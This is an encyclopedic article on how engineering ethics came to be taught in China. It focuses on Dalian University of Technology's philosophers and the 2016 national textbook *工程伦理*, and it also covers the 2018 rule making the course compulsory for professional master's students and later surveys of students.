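# Dalian University of Technology and the teaching of engineering ethics in China

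## The first engineering ethics courses in China and at Dalian

Engineering ethics (工程伦理) is the study and teaching of the moral questions that engineering projects raise: whether a project should go ahead, who gains, who bears the risks, and what its engineers owe to the public. Chinese universities began to teach it under that name around 2000. Dalian University of Technology, in the port city of Dalian in the north-eastern province of Liaoning, took up the subject early, and one of its philosophers, Wang Qian, later co-wrote the 2016 national textbook.

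Engineering ethics overlaps with an engineer's professional code but is wider. A code lists the duties that a profession sets for its members, such as honesty about test results or the disclosure of conflicts of interest. It applies to individual engineers, but many engineering failures involve decisions that no single engineer makes. On 23 July 2011, two passenger trains collided in Wenzhou, in Zhejiang province, killing 40 people and injuring 172. Wei and Yuan (2024), in *Engineering Ethics Education in China*, report that the official investigation found serious design defects in the train control equipment, lax inspection, and a poor emergency response after lightning had disabled the equipment. A professional code covers the designer of the faulty equipment but offers less help with the organisations that put it into service and ran trains on it.

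Chinese teachers differ on how far a course should go beyond the professional code. Li Zhengfeng, Cong Hangqing and Wang Qian, in *工程伦理* (Engineering Ethics, the national textbook), keep professional ethics at the centre and teach it through cases. Xiao Ping and Liu Lina (2021), in *工程硕士“工程伦理”课程教学逻辑解析*, an article on the logic of the master's course, start instead by defining engineering as making things to serve a social purpose, and ethics as the norms by which a society handles competing interests. They argue that everything engineers make places a burden on somebody, so ethical choices arise throughout the work. In their example, car designers must think about road conditions, energy supply and the habits of drivers and pedestrians, and can solve many problems at the design stage that would otherwise appear in use. Xiao and Liu conclude that the course should work on the ethical problems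 that arise within engineering rather than teach ethical or engineering theory as a system.

China has two kinds of master's degree in engineering. The academic degree trains researchers, while the professional degree prepares students to work as engineers. Engineering ethics became compulsory for the professional degree in 2018. Before that, whether students studied the subject depended largely on their university, and often on a handful of teachers there.

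### From a research project to an accreditation requirement

Chinese scholars were writing about the ethics of technology well before they spoke of engineering ethics. Liu Zeyuan, in the encyclopedia entry *Chinese Perspectives*, traces the modern work to 1978, when ethics stopped being a forbidden topic after the Cultural Revolution. Translations of Western books such as Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* came first, and Chinese books on medical and ecological ethics followed. Huang Linchu and Chen Aijuan published *Technological Ethics* in 1989. This work was usually called science and technology ethics (科技伦理), a broader field that includes the ethics of research, new technologies and engineering. Among the many books Liu lists for 2001 to 2003, only one, by Xiao Ping, is specifically about engineering ethics.

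Xiao worked at Southwest Jiaotong University in Chengdu. In *Research on Engineering Ethics Education in China's Science and Engineering Universities*, Fan and Li (2024) write that a 1998 research project there was the first time a Chinese university paid attention to engineering ethics, and that the project's results became the country's first textbook on the subject. They do not name the textbook, but it is probably Xiao's, which Liu dates to 2001.

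Fan and Li date China's first elective courses in engineering ethics to 2000, when several universities offered them. Xiao and Liu report that their own course at Southwest Jiaotong opened that year, with a team drawn from the humanities, social sciences, science and engineering. To learn how engineers think, the team sat in on design meetings, attended technical conferences on subjects such as solid waste, and visited construction sites, where they helped supervise railway building.

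In 2007 Zhejiang University hosted what Fan and Li call the first conference on engineering ethics. Scholars from Southwest Jiaotong and Dalian took part. They wanted a proper curriculum, higher standing for the subject and closer ties with the rest of an engineer's training.

Those hopes were still largely unmet seven years later. In *国外在线工程伦理教育模式分析与启示*, a study of online ethics teaching abroad, Zhang (2014) wrote that engineering ethics in China had no national standard or common syllabus. Accreditation, in which an outside body certifies that a degree meets professional standards, did not cover ethics either. Zhang Jing, who taught philosophy at Dalian, thought this was why universities had not fully taken up the subject. She contrasted this with the United States, where the accrediting body ABET requires ethics in every engineering programme it approves and the engineers' licensing examination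 also covers the subject.

The pressure that had been missing came from the Washington Accord, a 1989 agreement between national bodies that accredit engineering degrees. Each signatory treats the others' accredited programmes as substantially equivalent to its own, so a graduate of an accredited programme in one country should meet the academic requirements for entering the profession in another. China became a full signatory in 2016. According to Fan and Li's summary, students must be able to apply ethical principles correctly, abide by professional ethics and assume social responsibility, so a programme seeking recognition under the Accord has to include ethics in some form. According to Xiao and Liu, ethics content became an important indicator in the accreditation of engineering programmes, and demand for teachers rose sharply. In 2021, after teaching the course for two decades, they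 still described it as entirely new to Chinese engineering education, which suggests that few universities had taught it seriously before China joined.

### Dalian's philosophers and their courses

At Dalian, as at Southwest Jiaotong, the best-known teachers of the subject came from the humanities. Wang Qian had trained in the philosophy of science and technology. According to Dalian University of Technology's notice for one of his public lectures, *【名师讲堂第91期】王前教授讲述哲学思考的乐趣* (2017), he began graduate study at Northeast Normal University in 1979, became a full professor in 1993, received a doctorate from Northeastern University in 2000 and moved to Dalian in May 2002. By 2017 he headed the university's doctoral programme in philosophy. His career fits a wider change that Liu noticed at the turn of the century, when ethicists and philosophers of science and technology turned towards each other's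 subjects.

The other central figure was Wang Guoyu, a professor at Dalian until at least 2014. *中国科技伦理史纲* (Wang Guoyu, Yang Huimin and colleagues, 2006) is an outline history of science and technology ethics in China. Wang Qian was one of its four authors. Liu had remarked that China has long traditions in both ethics and the practical sciences but few studies connecting the two, so the book took up a neglected subject. It came out before the Zhejiang conference and is the earliest firmly dated sign of joint work on ethics at Dalian. Fan and Li also mention, without giving a date, a speech by Wang Guoyu at a national symposium on the teaching of engineering ethics. The speech covered the relations between engineering, ethics and engineers, and fairness and justice as principles of engineering.

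The university based this work in its Research Center on Science and Technology Ethics and Technology Management, whose staff study ethics, management and policy. Fan and Li credit the centre with bringing together teachers from the humanities and the sciences and with editing a yearbook on the philosophy of technology. Dalian University of Technology describes it as a key research base of Liaoning province and also lists a sister centre for big data and artificial intelligence. The university says it also chairs the committees for this field in two national societies, one for ethics and one for the "dialectics of nature", the traditional Chinese Marxist name for the philosophy of science. These posts are evidence of Dalian's standing among scholars, but they are little evidence of what its engineering students learned.

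Fan and Li write that engineering ethics education at Dalian "started early", but neither they nor Zhang nor the university's notice on Wang Qian gives the year of the first course, the level of the students, the number of hours, or whether the course was elective or compulsory. In 2011 Wang Qian was still arguing for the subject's place in the curriculum. Zhang cites his article from that year on the necessity and urgency of teaching engineering ethics in universities of science and engineering. The earliest Dalian course that can be dated is an online one from 2012.

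More is known about the later teaching. Fan and Li describe four-part courses for students at different levels. The first part covers the basic concepts and principles of ethics. In the second, students use real engineering cases to examine safety, environmental protection, human rights and privacy. The third covers professional ethics and the engineer's responsibility to society, and the fourth covers teamwork and professional communication, including how to handle conflicts over ethics and interests. Outside these courses, the engineering and science schools hold regular lectures on risk, safety, responsibility and justice, and the humanities school has run a discussion salon on professional standards for new engineers.

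Dalian differs most clearly from the Beijing Institute of Technology, the other university in Fan and Li's comparison, in who teaches the course. In Beijing the teachers come from schools such as automation, computer science and optoelectronics. At Dalian most of those who lead the seminars and salons come from the humanities and social sciences, though engineers and university leaders also do some of the teaching. Fan and Li think the mixture works well because philosophers give the course a sound theoretical basis and engineers bring livelier cases. This is plausible, but they did not test it at Dalian. Their student questionnaire went to a different university, which they call E University.

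The online course "Science, Technology and Engineering Ethics" (科学技术与工程伦理) is Dalian's best-documented early contribution. According to Fan and Li, it opened in 2012 and covered academic integrity, the ethical issues of advanced and conventional technologies, and engineering accidents, with case videos alongside the lectures. Zhang adds that Wang Qian taught the course in five episodes, which anyone could watch for free on national open-course websites. Zhang, who was Wang Qian's colleague at Dalian and so not an outside observer, reports that viewers received the course well and calls it an important step for online engineering ethics education in China.

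The five recorded lectures were modest compared with the online courses abroad that Zhang describes in her article. She defines online education as teaching in which teachers and students in different places interact substantially through a network, and she considers discussion the essential part of teaching ethics because students have to reason about choices that have no standard answer. Universities abroad had offered courses of that kind for a decade. Deakin University in Australia began one in 2000 for computing students, enrolling more than 500 at a time and dividing them into groups of ten, each with a tutor. At Virginia Tech, between 2001 and 2003, engineering students debated online whether it is moral for engineers to design weapons, writing and replying in their own time. Zhang recommended open lectures like the five recorded ones as something Chinese universities could do while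 engineering ethics still lacked an official place in the curriculum.

Fan and Li maintain that the course was ahead of others in China. In July 2013 Zhang searched CNKI, the main Chinese database of academic journals, and found no article on teaching engineering ethics online in China. This is consistent with their claim, since if many such courses had existed, there would probably have been articles about them. But the search also missed the Dalian course, which was already running, so it could have missed others too.

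### Practical effectiveness and the unity of knowledge and action

Wang Qian's writing on teaching is mainly about the difficulty that students can learn the principles of ethics and still fail to use them. *Directing engineering ethics training toward practical effectiveness*, his 2015 article in the journal *Technology in Society*, begins with how people in the field tend to see engineering ethics, as a form of professional ethics. Critics had recently called for something broader that would make more difference in practice. In response, the article proposes a model of "practical effectiveness" made up of interpretation, operation and dialogue. It draws on Western philosophy of technology and on science and technology studies, which examines how science and technology develop within society.

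Suppose a class considers a design team that can save money by using a cheaper valve. Interpretation would mean seeing that this technical choice is also a moral one, since it moves some risk from the company to the people who live near the plant. Operation would mean turning that understanding into something an engineer can do, such as writing a specification, running a test or refusing to approve the design. Dialogue would mean talking with others who have a stake, including managers, operators and residents, whose views may change the first interpretation. The Dalian course that Fan and Li describe has parts that roughly correspond to these three (concepts, case analysis and communication training), though they do not connect it with the 2015 model. The argument for the model is philosophical, and researchers would have to compare students taught this way with others to show that it works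 in practice.

Two years later the Dalian group had some evidence of this difficulty. Wang Qian, Yang Zhongkai and colleagues (2017), in *高校理工科学生科技伦理意识的问题与对策*, used a questionnaire to study the ethical awareness of science and engineering students at dozens of universities. They found that students' understanding was uneven and that there was a gap between what students knew and what they did, which they attributed mainly to teaching that did not go deep enough. A questionnaire measures conduct poorly because students report on themselves, but it can show that they recognise a principle without feeling bound by it.

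Chinese teachers describe closing this gap as the unity of knowledge and action (知行合一), a doctrine of the Ming dynasty philosopher Wang Yangming. He held that a person who knows what is right but does not do it does not yet truly know it. Applied to engineering, the doctrine implies that a student who can recite a safety rule but would sign off an unsafe design under pressure has not learned the rule. Examinations on theory therefore test the wrong thing, and students need practice in judging particular situations.

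Wang Qian and Yan Ping based their 2019 account of ethics teaching at the 5TU, a group of five Chinese technical universities that includes Dalian, on this principle. The name parallels that of the 3TU, the Dutch technical universities of Delft, Eindhoven and Twente. *“负责任创新”的伦理探索* (2013), a conference report, records that the two groups met at Dalian on 29 and 30 October 2012 to discuss responsible innovation. According to the summary in *The Importance of Ethics in Modern Universities of Technology* (Taebi, van den Hoven and Bird, 2019), the Chinese teaching draws mainly on the country's intellectual and cultural tradition and on practical cases. Teachers combine traditional Chinese ethics with foreign experience and methods to prepare students to solve real-world ethical problems. Chinese students may already be familiar with the reasons found in the tradition, and they can apply them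 to the cases.

Wang and Yan's 2019 essay is good evidence of what these teachers were trying to do, but weaker evidence of what happened across the five universities. Wang's own university belonged to the group they were describing. The essay appeared in a special issue of *Science and Engineering Ethics* that Taebi and colleagues edited after a 2013 workshop at Delft. The editors paired it, as a commentary, with a paper on a new university of technology in South Africa, and they describe the commentaries as short essays meant to add a further perspective. The essay is also about science and technology ethics, a broader field of which engineering ethics courses are only a part.

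Xiao and Liu state the same principle in the same words at Southwest Jiaotong, and take it rather literally. Their students learn the basic material on their own from an online course and use class time for discussion. During the term each group also carries out a public service project, usually on campus. The students find a problem, investigate it, work out a solution, submit it to the office responsible and report back to the class. Xiao and Liu value these projects partly because they expose students' moral weaknesses, which a teacher can then address. Students have to act themselves in these projects, unlike in case analysis of the kind taught at Dalian, where they judge what somebody else should have done.

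### Competing claims to be first

Dalian's claim to be a pioneer is strongest for its online course. Southwest Jiaotong had a research project on engineering ethics, under that name, in 1998, before any dated research at Dalian. Its classroom course dates from 2000, two years before Wang Qian arrived in Dalian. Someone else at Dalian may have taught the subject before him, but the sources that describe the university as early in the field do not name such a teacher or course.

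Fan and Li make a rival claim for the Beijing Institute of Technology, which they call the first university in China to offer engineering ethics courses because it introduced compulsory courses in science and engineering ethics in 2013. As stated, the claim is wrong. Fan and Li themselves date the first electives at Chinese universities to 2000, and they report that the Beijing institute offered electives to undergraduates before it made any course compulsory. The first-hand account from Southwest Jiaotong also suggests that the claim is wrong.

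Fan and Li may have meant that the institute was the first to make such a course compulsory. That would be a more interesting claim, because a compulsory course reaches students who would never have chosen it. The Beijing course they describe is small, at 16 hours for one credit. Their paper does not show that it was the first compulsory course, because they do not compare its date with that of any other. They also write that Dalian has compulsory courses but do not say when these began, so a Dalian course could have started before 2013 or well after it.

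## The national textbook and Dalian's part in it

The common syllabus that Zhang Jing had found missing in 2014 appeared two years later, along with a national textbook. Both came from the National Steering Committee for Professional Engineering Degree Graduate Education, which guides universities on their practice-oriented engineering degrees. Its secretariat is in the graduate school of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and its chairman in 2016, Qiu Yong, was also Tsinghua's president.

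### Who wrote the book

The committee organised the writing of *工程伦理* (Engineering Ethics), which Tsinghua University Press published in August 2016. The publisher's flyer names chief editor Li Zhengfeng of Tsinghua, Cong Hangqing of Zhejiang University and Wang Qian of Dalian as authors, along with unnamed "others". It also lists the Beijing Institute of Technology and Peking Union Medical College among the team's five institutions. Qiu Yong and Wu Qidi, a former vice-minister of education, each wrote a foreword.

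It is unclear which chapters Wang or any colleague from Dalian wrote. The flyer, the committee's syllabus and Dalian's own publication record do not credit individual chapters, though the publication record lists Li as first author and Wang and Cong as co-authors. According to the timetable for the first teacher-training course, in the committee's notice of 18 August 2016, Wang shared a session on responsibility, justice and the environment with Lei Yi of Tsinghua and Li Shixin of the Beijing Institute of Technology. Those are the subjects of chapters 2 to 4, but teaching them does not show that Wang wrote any of those chapters.

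The timetable is better evidence of how the universities divided the work. Tsinghua staff, nearly all from its engineering departments, taught six of the seven sessions on particular fields of engineering, and a professor from Peking Union taught the seventh, on medicine. Wang was the only lecturer from Dalian. Tsinghua largely ran the project, and Dalian contributed one of the three named authors.

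### The launch and the training of teachers

The committee presented the book at Tsinghua University (清华大学) on 25 August 2016. The university reported the event the next day and quoted from Qiu's foreword. According to the programme, Zhao Zhouli, a vice-president of the steelmaker Baosteel and vice-chairman of the committee, was to read an appeal to universities to strengthen the subject. The three named authors were then to join a panel with the environmental engineer Qian Yi and Li Bocong, who spoke on the philosophy of engineering. The committee also asked universities to make the course compulsory and give credits for it, two years before the national rule.

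Few universities had anyone to teach such a course, so training began the same afternoon. The committee planned four short sessions within a year, with 420 places in all. It had planned 100 places for the second session, in January 2017, but 193 teachers from 81 institutions completed it, according to the organisers' report. More than 80% of them came from engineering schools, and twelve members of the textbook's writing group taught them. According to the organisers' summary of the closing reports, participants said some teachers had been at a loss about the subject beforehand, and linked the course to a recent speech by Xi Jinping on ideological and political work in universities.

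By July 2018 the programme had reached its fourteenth session, at Harbin Engineering University. The notice for that session lists Wang Qian as the opening lecturer, speaking on ethics teaching and the problems common to all engineering. He was therefore still involved in the project well after publication, and through these sessions he reached teachers far beyond Dalian. Participants had to attend for 24 hours, write a short report and work in groups on a lesson plan, which a representative then presented.

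Teachers could also use an online course on the platform XuetangX, and the printed chapters had QR codes linking to further reading. In September 2016 the committee sent universities a notice about free copies of the textbook and how to order more.

### Five general chapters and seven on particular fields

The committee explained the book's design in *《工程伦理》课程教学大纲* (2016), its model syllabus. The general part (通论) has five chapters on issues common to all engineering, and the special part (分论) has seven on particular fields. Teachers may teach the whole book or choose the chapters that suit their students.

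Chapter 1 introduces the concepts, including the difference between engineering ethics and the ethics of engineers. Its opening case is the dispute over hydropower on the Nu River in south-western China. Chapter 2 covers risk, safety and responsibility. Chapter 3 covers value, interests and justice, including who can afford what engineers build and who suffers from it. Chapter 4 deals with the environment, including whether people have moral duties to nature itself. Chapter 5 is about the professional ethics of engineers.

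The special part applies these ideas to civil, hydraulic, chemical, nuclear, information, environmental and biomedical engineering. The civil engineering chapter compares the codes of the American and British societies of civil engineers. The chemical chapter follows a product from research through design, production, storage and transport to use, with ethical problems at each stage. In the environmental chapter, students discuss what to do when a project meets the national standard but may still pollute. The biomedical chapter covers informed consent and the balance of risk and benefit, and the chapter on information and big data covers privacy and rights over data.

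The committee gives each topic one, two or three stars to show how well students should know it. The definition of engineering gets one star, while ethical dilemmas, the principles for dealing with them and the steps to follow get three. The committee clearly wanted students to concentrate on making decisions, though its first aim for the course is a deep understanding of concepts and theory.

It suggests basing 50% of the final mark on an open-book examination, 20% on coursework and 30% on the discussion of important cases. Universities can change these weights. Lanzhou University's 2024 syllabus for materials science undergraduates has no examination and bases 40% of the mark on a report and 20% each on coursework, case analysis and class discussion.

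Because the teaching relied heavily on cases, the committee also planned a library of 30 to 40, about three for each chapter. Under the rules for writing them, each case should be a true story of 5,000 to 6,000 Chinese characters, with questions that have no obvious right answer. Teachers should be able to put students in the position of different people in the story and make them decide what to do. The thirty suggested subjects include the chemical leak at Bhopal, the *Challenger* space shuttle, wildlife crossings on the Qinghai–Tibet railway and privacy on social media.

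The rules require writers to leave room for argument, but also to identify which ethical principles the people involved broke and to give a clear conclusion. About a third of the suggested cases are accidents or safety scandals. In these cases students know from the start that something went badly wrong, so they learn to explain a failure, which is easier than recognising one in advance.

### From identifying a problem to acting on it

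The last part of chapter 1 gives a three-step method for handling an ethical problem. Students identify the problem, apply the relevant principles in order of priority, and then follow a procedure for dealing with it.

Identifying a problem means looking at everyone who takes part in a project or is affected by it and asking what is at stake for each. The hydraulic engineering chapter sorts the possible problems into technical ethics, the distribution of interests, the environment and professional conduct, and a single decision can raise all four.

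The principles come partly from the main traditions of moral philosophy. Utilitarians judge an action by the total good and harm it does, and deontologists by whether it respects duties that hold whatever the consequences. In contract theory, an arrangement is fair if the people who live under it have agreed to it, or would have reason to. Virtue ethics considers the character of the person acting. Students need an order of priority because these traditions can give conflicting answers. The syllabus puts the health, safety and welfare of the public first, though it does not set out a complete ranking. The course at Lanzhou, which uses the book, teaches three basic principles: humanity, social justice and harmony between people and nature.

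The procedure is clearest in chapter 2, which applies it to risk. The people responsible for a project disclose what they know, identify who has a stake in it and negotiate with them. Chapter 5 adds advice for engineers who face conflicting demands. For example, an engineer with a conflict of interest should act in a way that keeps the trust of all the parties.

### The Uchangi dam

One discussion question for the hydraulic engineering chapter concerns the Uchangi dam in India. People living around the dam negotiated with the government's water planning department, with help from hydraulic engineers from non-governmental organisations. The residents took part in planning the design, and the negotiations produced the final scheme. The committee describes the outcome as a contract because the residents knew, understood and accepted the risks before they agreed. It considers the independent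 engineers decisive because they enabled the two sides to communicate about risk.

The committee took the case from a 2010 article by Zhu Qin and Wang Qian that reviewed European and American research on the ethical assessment of engineering risk. They had already argued in *技术后果评价的伦理视角* (2008) that the consequences of modern technology were becoming harder to foresee and that ethics had a distinct part in judging them. The syllabus cites no other academic article, so this citation is the clearest sign of Wang's research there, though it does not show that he wrote the chapter. Li Danxun, a hydraulic engineer at Tsinghua, taught the chapter's subject at the first training course.

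A class using the method would begin by identifying the problem. The syllabus does not explain what the residents wanted changed, so students have to start from what dams generally do. A dam stores water for farms and towns, often some distance away, while people near the reservoir may lose land or homes and people below the wall would be in danger if it failed. The height and position of the wall affect all these groups, so a technical choice about the design is also a choice about who benefits and who bears the risk.

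The next task is to identify the stakeholders, meaning everyone whose interests the project affects. At Uchangi these obviously included the residents and the planning department. They might also include farmers further downstream, who might want a larger dam than the residents did. Chapter 3 also has students consider future generations, animals and plants, which have interests but cannot take part in a negotiation. An agreement between residents and planners could leave all of these out.

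On acceptable risk, the committee teaches that engineers can only keep risk within limits that people accept, because some accidents will happen however strict the precautions. An engineer can estimate how likely a dam is to fail, but cannot decide from that figure alone whether the people living below the dam should have to bear the risk. The committee treats this as a question of justice, since a risk that seems small to a distant planner may fall entirely on one village.

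In *工程风险感知及其伦理启示探析* (2016), Yan Kunru of South China University of Technology argues that the parties to a project perceive its risks differently and that their perceptions change. She connects this with how familiar a risk is, how catastrophic it could be and how well people can predict and control it. Her argument helps explain why the engineers from outside the government mattered at Uchangi. They could tell residents what the planners' figures meant, and residents had less reason to suspect them of defending a design already chosen.

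Public participation is the last of the three ideas. Chapter 3 covers two ways to treat people who lose from a project. The builders can compensate them, or the people affected can take part in the decision, which makes the procedure fairer. Residents who receive compensation may have had no say in the design, but at Uchangi they helped to shape it. A supporter of contract theory would count their consent as a reason to think the result fair. A utilitarian would still ask whether the new design provided enough water for everyone who needed it.

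Students could find weak points in the contract argument for themselves. Consent means little if the residents could not have refused, or if a few of them spoke for the rest. The independent engineers may also have had their own views about dams. The syllabus does not describe the rejected designs or give the dam's size, its cost or the number of people affected, so students can examine the reasoning but cannot check whether the final scheme was the best one.

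The committee then asks whether this approach would be feasible in Chinese hydraulic engineering, and leaves the answer open. A student who thinks it would be could cite chapter 3, which already includes public participation among the ways to reconcile interests and tells engineers to respond to reasonable local objections. But planners can consult the public and still make the decision themselves. Making the design depend on an agreement, as at Uchangi, asks much more of a planning department.

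Other questions for the same chapter give reasons for doubt. In one, the committee observes that the Chinese media tend to praise people displaced by dams for their sacrifice but pay little attention to what happens to them as individuals. Another compares two eminent hydraulic engineers, Zhang Guangdou, whom the state honoured, and Huang Wanli, who was treated unjustly and lost the chance to work on many major projects. If a contract needs engineers who can advise residents independently, students have to consider what an engineer in China might lose by doing so.

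A similar Indian project suggests that joint design also depends on political organisation. According to an article abstract indexed by PhilPapers, village farmers, engineers and activists jointly designed the Baliraja Memorial Dam in Maharashtra to share water among 400 families. They belonged to a movement that opposed the state's support for water-hungry sugarcane farming, and their success encouraged other communities to press the irrigation authorities. Joint design at Baliraja grew out of this movement, which a government department could not reproduce simply by adding a consultation to its planning procedure.

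### The second edition and a criticism of the approach

The committee was already planning a "living" second edition in January 2017, and Tsinghua University Press published it in 2019 with the same three lead authors. Wei and Yuan cite it as their source for the Wenzhou train collision but do not describe how it differs from the first edition, so it is unclear whether the twelve chapters changed. Their 2024 chapter lists no later edition, though it does list a separate collection of engineering ethics cases that the same press published in 2022.

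At least two universities kept using the first edition after a later one appeared. Soochow University assigned the 2016 book to its robotics students in a syllabus revised in May 2023. The syllabus also repeated many of the committee's aims word for word. Lanzhou still assigned the book in October 2024.

The most relevant criticism is of the general approach. In *面向中国实践的工程管理伦理研究* (2022), Fang Dongping, Li Wenqi, Zhang Hengli and colleagues argue that an ethics centred on engineers does not fully fit engineering practice in China, where managers play an important role. They want managers to become the main subject of the field, with their own training and guidelines for the whole of a project. They base this on theoretical analysis, case research and discussions with experts.

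Fang and colleagues do not name the textbook, and its authors do not appear to have replied. The criticism partly applies to the book. Li, Cong and Wang centred the teaching on professional ethics, and the committee itself lists how ordinary technical staff can do anything about justice in a project as a difficult point. But the book is also meant for engineering managers, and chapter 2 separates the responsibility of the individual engineer from that of the engineering community. The section on construction draws on the code of the American Project Management Institute. Managers would find useful material in the book, but they would have to look for it in a course designed mainly for engineers.

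## The course requirement for professional master's students and its results

In the two years after the textbook came out, the steering committee went from recommending a course in engineering ethics to making it compulsory for professional master's students in engineering.

### From recommendation to rule

The committee set out its reasons in May 2016, and from the start it considered ethics alongside political education. Li Dan and Zheng Shiliang (2019) summarise the reasons in *研究生工程伦理教育中融入劳模文化的创新实践探索*, an article on teaching engineering ethics through the example of model workers. They write, drawing on a paper by the committee's secretary-general, Yang Bin, and two colleagues, that the engineering master's already covered political education and the theory of each speciality fairly completely, but its courses on professional ethics were weak. At its general meeting that year, the committee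 also adopted a description of the graduates it wanted: correct in political thinking, socially responsible, well grounded in theory and method, and strong in applied technology. Its report on the January 2017 teacher training repeats this description.

In its notice that August, the committee expressed only a "hope" that universities would make the course compulsory, so a university that ignored the request broke no rule. The committee also wanted experienced engineers and well-known teachers to give new engineering postgraduates a first lesson in ethics, and it had made a promotional film for universities to show.

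The committee then began to track how many universities had responded. Its index of notices includes a questionnaire on the course from 7 March 2017 and, a month later, a list of the courses offered across the country. The committee was also drafting new guidance on the whole degree, for which it had started a research project in January 2017. It consulted universities and companies and approved a text at its meeting that year. The State Council's Academic Degrees Committee was reorganising the engineering degrees at the time, so the steering committee added the changes and approved the guidance again in 2018.

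In a training notice from January 2018, the committee described the course as compulsory "in principle". By July, in its notice for the Harbin session, it wrote that the course had "formally" joined the compulsory common courses. The committee cited document 14 of 2018, with which the State Council's academic degrees office, which works inside the Ministry of Education, had forwarded the guidance to universities.

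### What the guidance requires

*关于制订工程类硕士专业学位研究生培养方案的指导意见* (2018), the guidance on training programmes for engineering master's students, is addressed to the universities that award the degree. It covers both full-time and part-time students, but not undergraduates or academic master's students. Engineering doctorates come under a separate plan, which the degrees office forwarded on 4 May 2018. The master's degree now has eight categories, listed in the committee's 2023 thesis requirements: electronic information, machinery, materials and chemicals, resources and environment, energy and power, civil and hydraulic engineering, biology and medicine, and transport.

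The guidance lists engineering ethics as a common course, together with political theory and a foreign language. The committee calls it compulsory only in the attached official explanation, citing the importance of social responsibility and professional conduct. Neither text sets a number of credits for ethics. Students need at least 32 credits, 24 of them from courses, and each credit is 16 to 20 hours of teaching. Each university decides how to divide the credits, so it can meet the requirement with a one-credit course, about 4% of the minimum coursework.

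The guidance does not prescribe a textbook. The explanation puts the course's name in the Chinese marks for titles, and the national textbook has the same name, but the committee gives no author or publisher. It also sets out no inspection or penalty for a university that omits the course.

In a May 2018 commentary, the committee's secretariat compared the guidance with the two sets of rules it replaced. The 1999 rules, for students who kept their jobs while studying, fixed political theory at two credits and a foreign language at five. The 2009 rules, for full-time students, were looser. Both sets expected graduates to have good professional ethics, but students did not have to take a course in the subject until the 2018 guidance required it.

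Later documents kept the requirement. Under the 2023 thesis requirements, a master's thesis should reflect the norms of engineering ethics as well as academic norms. Under new guidance on the degree, posted on the committee's website in April 2026, universities "must offer" political theory, a foreign language and courses of the engineering ethics type. The last phrase is broader than the single course title of 2018 and seems to allow courses with other names. Universities still decide the credits. The model programme posted with the guidance lowers the minimum to 28 credits, 21 of them from courses, without a separate figure for ethics. It also requires thesis topics to conform to ethical norms.

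### Sixteen hours or thirty-two

Because the guidance leaves the details open, students at the same university can take quite different courses. At the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, Zhan Ge's compulsory course lasts 16 hours and carries one credit. It begins with the professional ethics of engineers, then covers risk, safety and responsibility, followed by value, interests and justice, much like the general part of the textbook. Tang Bin's course is also compulsory, lasts 16 hours and opens with the same session, but then covers laboratory safety, biomedical and pharmaceutical engineering, data ethics, supervision inside companies, and confidentiality.

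A third course at the university, *Ethics in Engineering and Research*, has 32 hours and carries two credits. Aung Ko Ko Kyaw teaches it in English to graduate students. It covers research integrity and the protection of research participants, which matter more to future researchers than to people who will run chemical plants.

A two-credit course may contain no more ethics than a one-credit course. The Beijing Institute of Technology's syllabus for "Engineering Ethics and Comprehensive Quality" also has 32 hours, but only 16 are on engineering ethics. The rest cover finding and writing up scientific information, and mental health, including close relationships and coping with stress. Fan and Li describe the course as an elective offered alongside the institute's 16-hour compulsory course. The rule does not cover undergraduates, but those studying robotics at Soochow University can choose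 a 36-hour elective.

The courses' stated aims vary much less than their content. The Beijing course and the two 16-hour courses in Shenzhen all aim, in nearly the same words, to make students aware of ethics, teach them the norms and enable them to solve complex ethical problems in practice. The last aim is ambitious for 16 hours, especially if the teacher also has to cover the concepts and several fields of engineering.

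### What students know, and what they say they would do

The 2017 questionnaire by Wang Qian and his Dalian colleagues shows the situation before the course became compulsory. Besides the gap between knowledge and conduct, they found that students misunderstood some basic ideas of ethics, and they partly blamed unsuitable teaching methods and the subject's low standing. Making the course compulsory could raise its standing, but would not by itself improve the teaching. The survey covered science and technology ethics in general and included science as well as engineering students, so it is only a rough baseline for the master's course.

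The fullest study of students who had taken a compulsory course comes from Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan, which introduced its course in 2019. *Situation of Engineering Ethics Education of Postgraduates in China* (Zhong, Xing and colleagues, 2023) surveyed full-time postgraduates who took the course between 2020 and 2022. Students answered anonymously online as part of their coursework. The researchers report collecting 735 questionnaires, discarding 57 and using 608, which leaves 70 unaccounted for.

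After the course, 84% of the students agreed that they would always follow engineering ethics in their future work. About 85% thought an engineer should tell the public about a project's risks, and 91% wanted engineers to consider the interests of vulnerable groups. About 92% said the course had strengthened their awareness. But few students would disagree with such statements in a questionnaire from their own course, even an anonymous one. There was also no survey before the course and no comparison group, so the answers don't measure how much the course changed the students' views.

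The results were less favorable when the researchers asked students who had just finished the course to choose the highest value in engineering ethics. Of these students, 63% chose the safety and welfare of the public, which the researchers counted as correct and which the committee's model syllabus puts first. Another 28% chose duty and 8% chose the environment.

Zhong and colleagues also found that the 92 students with work experience were less willing to commit to following the code. They report an average of 3.87 out of 5 for this group and 4.14 for the others, and infer that exposure to the workplace affects how people behave. However, the experienced group's answers in their table average 3.98, which reduces the gap from 0.27 to 0.16 and makes it only borderline significant. Even if the difference is real, these students may have been more realistic about what an employer would let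 them do.

Besides collecting opinions, the researchers looked at how students judged unfamiliar cases, which is much closer to what an engineer has to do than agreeing with a principle. In the course examination, students of civil engineering and mechanics chose two of five cases to analyse, and the researchers collected 196 responses. The cases included the Nu River hydropower dispute, the 2015 explosions at the port of Tianjin, a bridge collapse and the choices facing designers of self-driving cars. Experienced teachers checked whether the students had applied the right principles and reasoned clearly.

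Zhong and colleagues describe the answers only in general terms. They write that students weighed the advantages and drawbacks of a technology, tried to balance the interests of different groups and usually appealed to sustainable development on environmental questions. They do not give marks or say how many students reasoned badly. The Nu River case also opens the national textbook, so some students may have been repeating an analysis they had already studied. The researchers conclude that students "really combined ethics with their behavior", but nobody observed any behaviour, and elsewhere in the article they warn that good awareness does not necessarily predict good conduct.

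Fan and Li's survey at what they call E University covered a broader group of students. They collected 369 questionnaires, of which 338 were valid. On a five-point scale, students rated the importance of engineering ethics education to people like themselves at 3.95, but their understanding of its content at only 3.36. They rated the statement that safety should come before economic benefit at 4.28. Their stronger agreement on priorities than on their knowledge of the subject fits the uneven understanding that the Dalian group had found earlier.

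In the same survey, 32.84% of students had taken no course in engineering ethics, 26.92% had taken an elective and 40.24% had taken a compulsory course. The 2018 rule applied to only 154 of the 338 students, those on professional master's degrees. It did not apply to the 67 undergraduates, 84 academic master's students and 33 doctoral students, so the 32.84% figure is not evidence of a failure to apply the rule.

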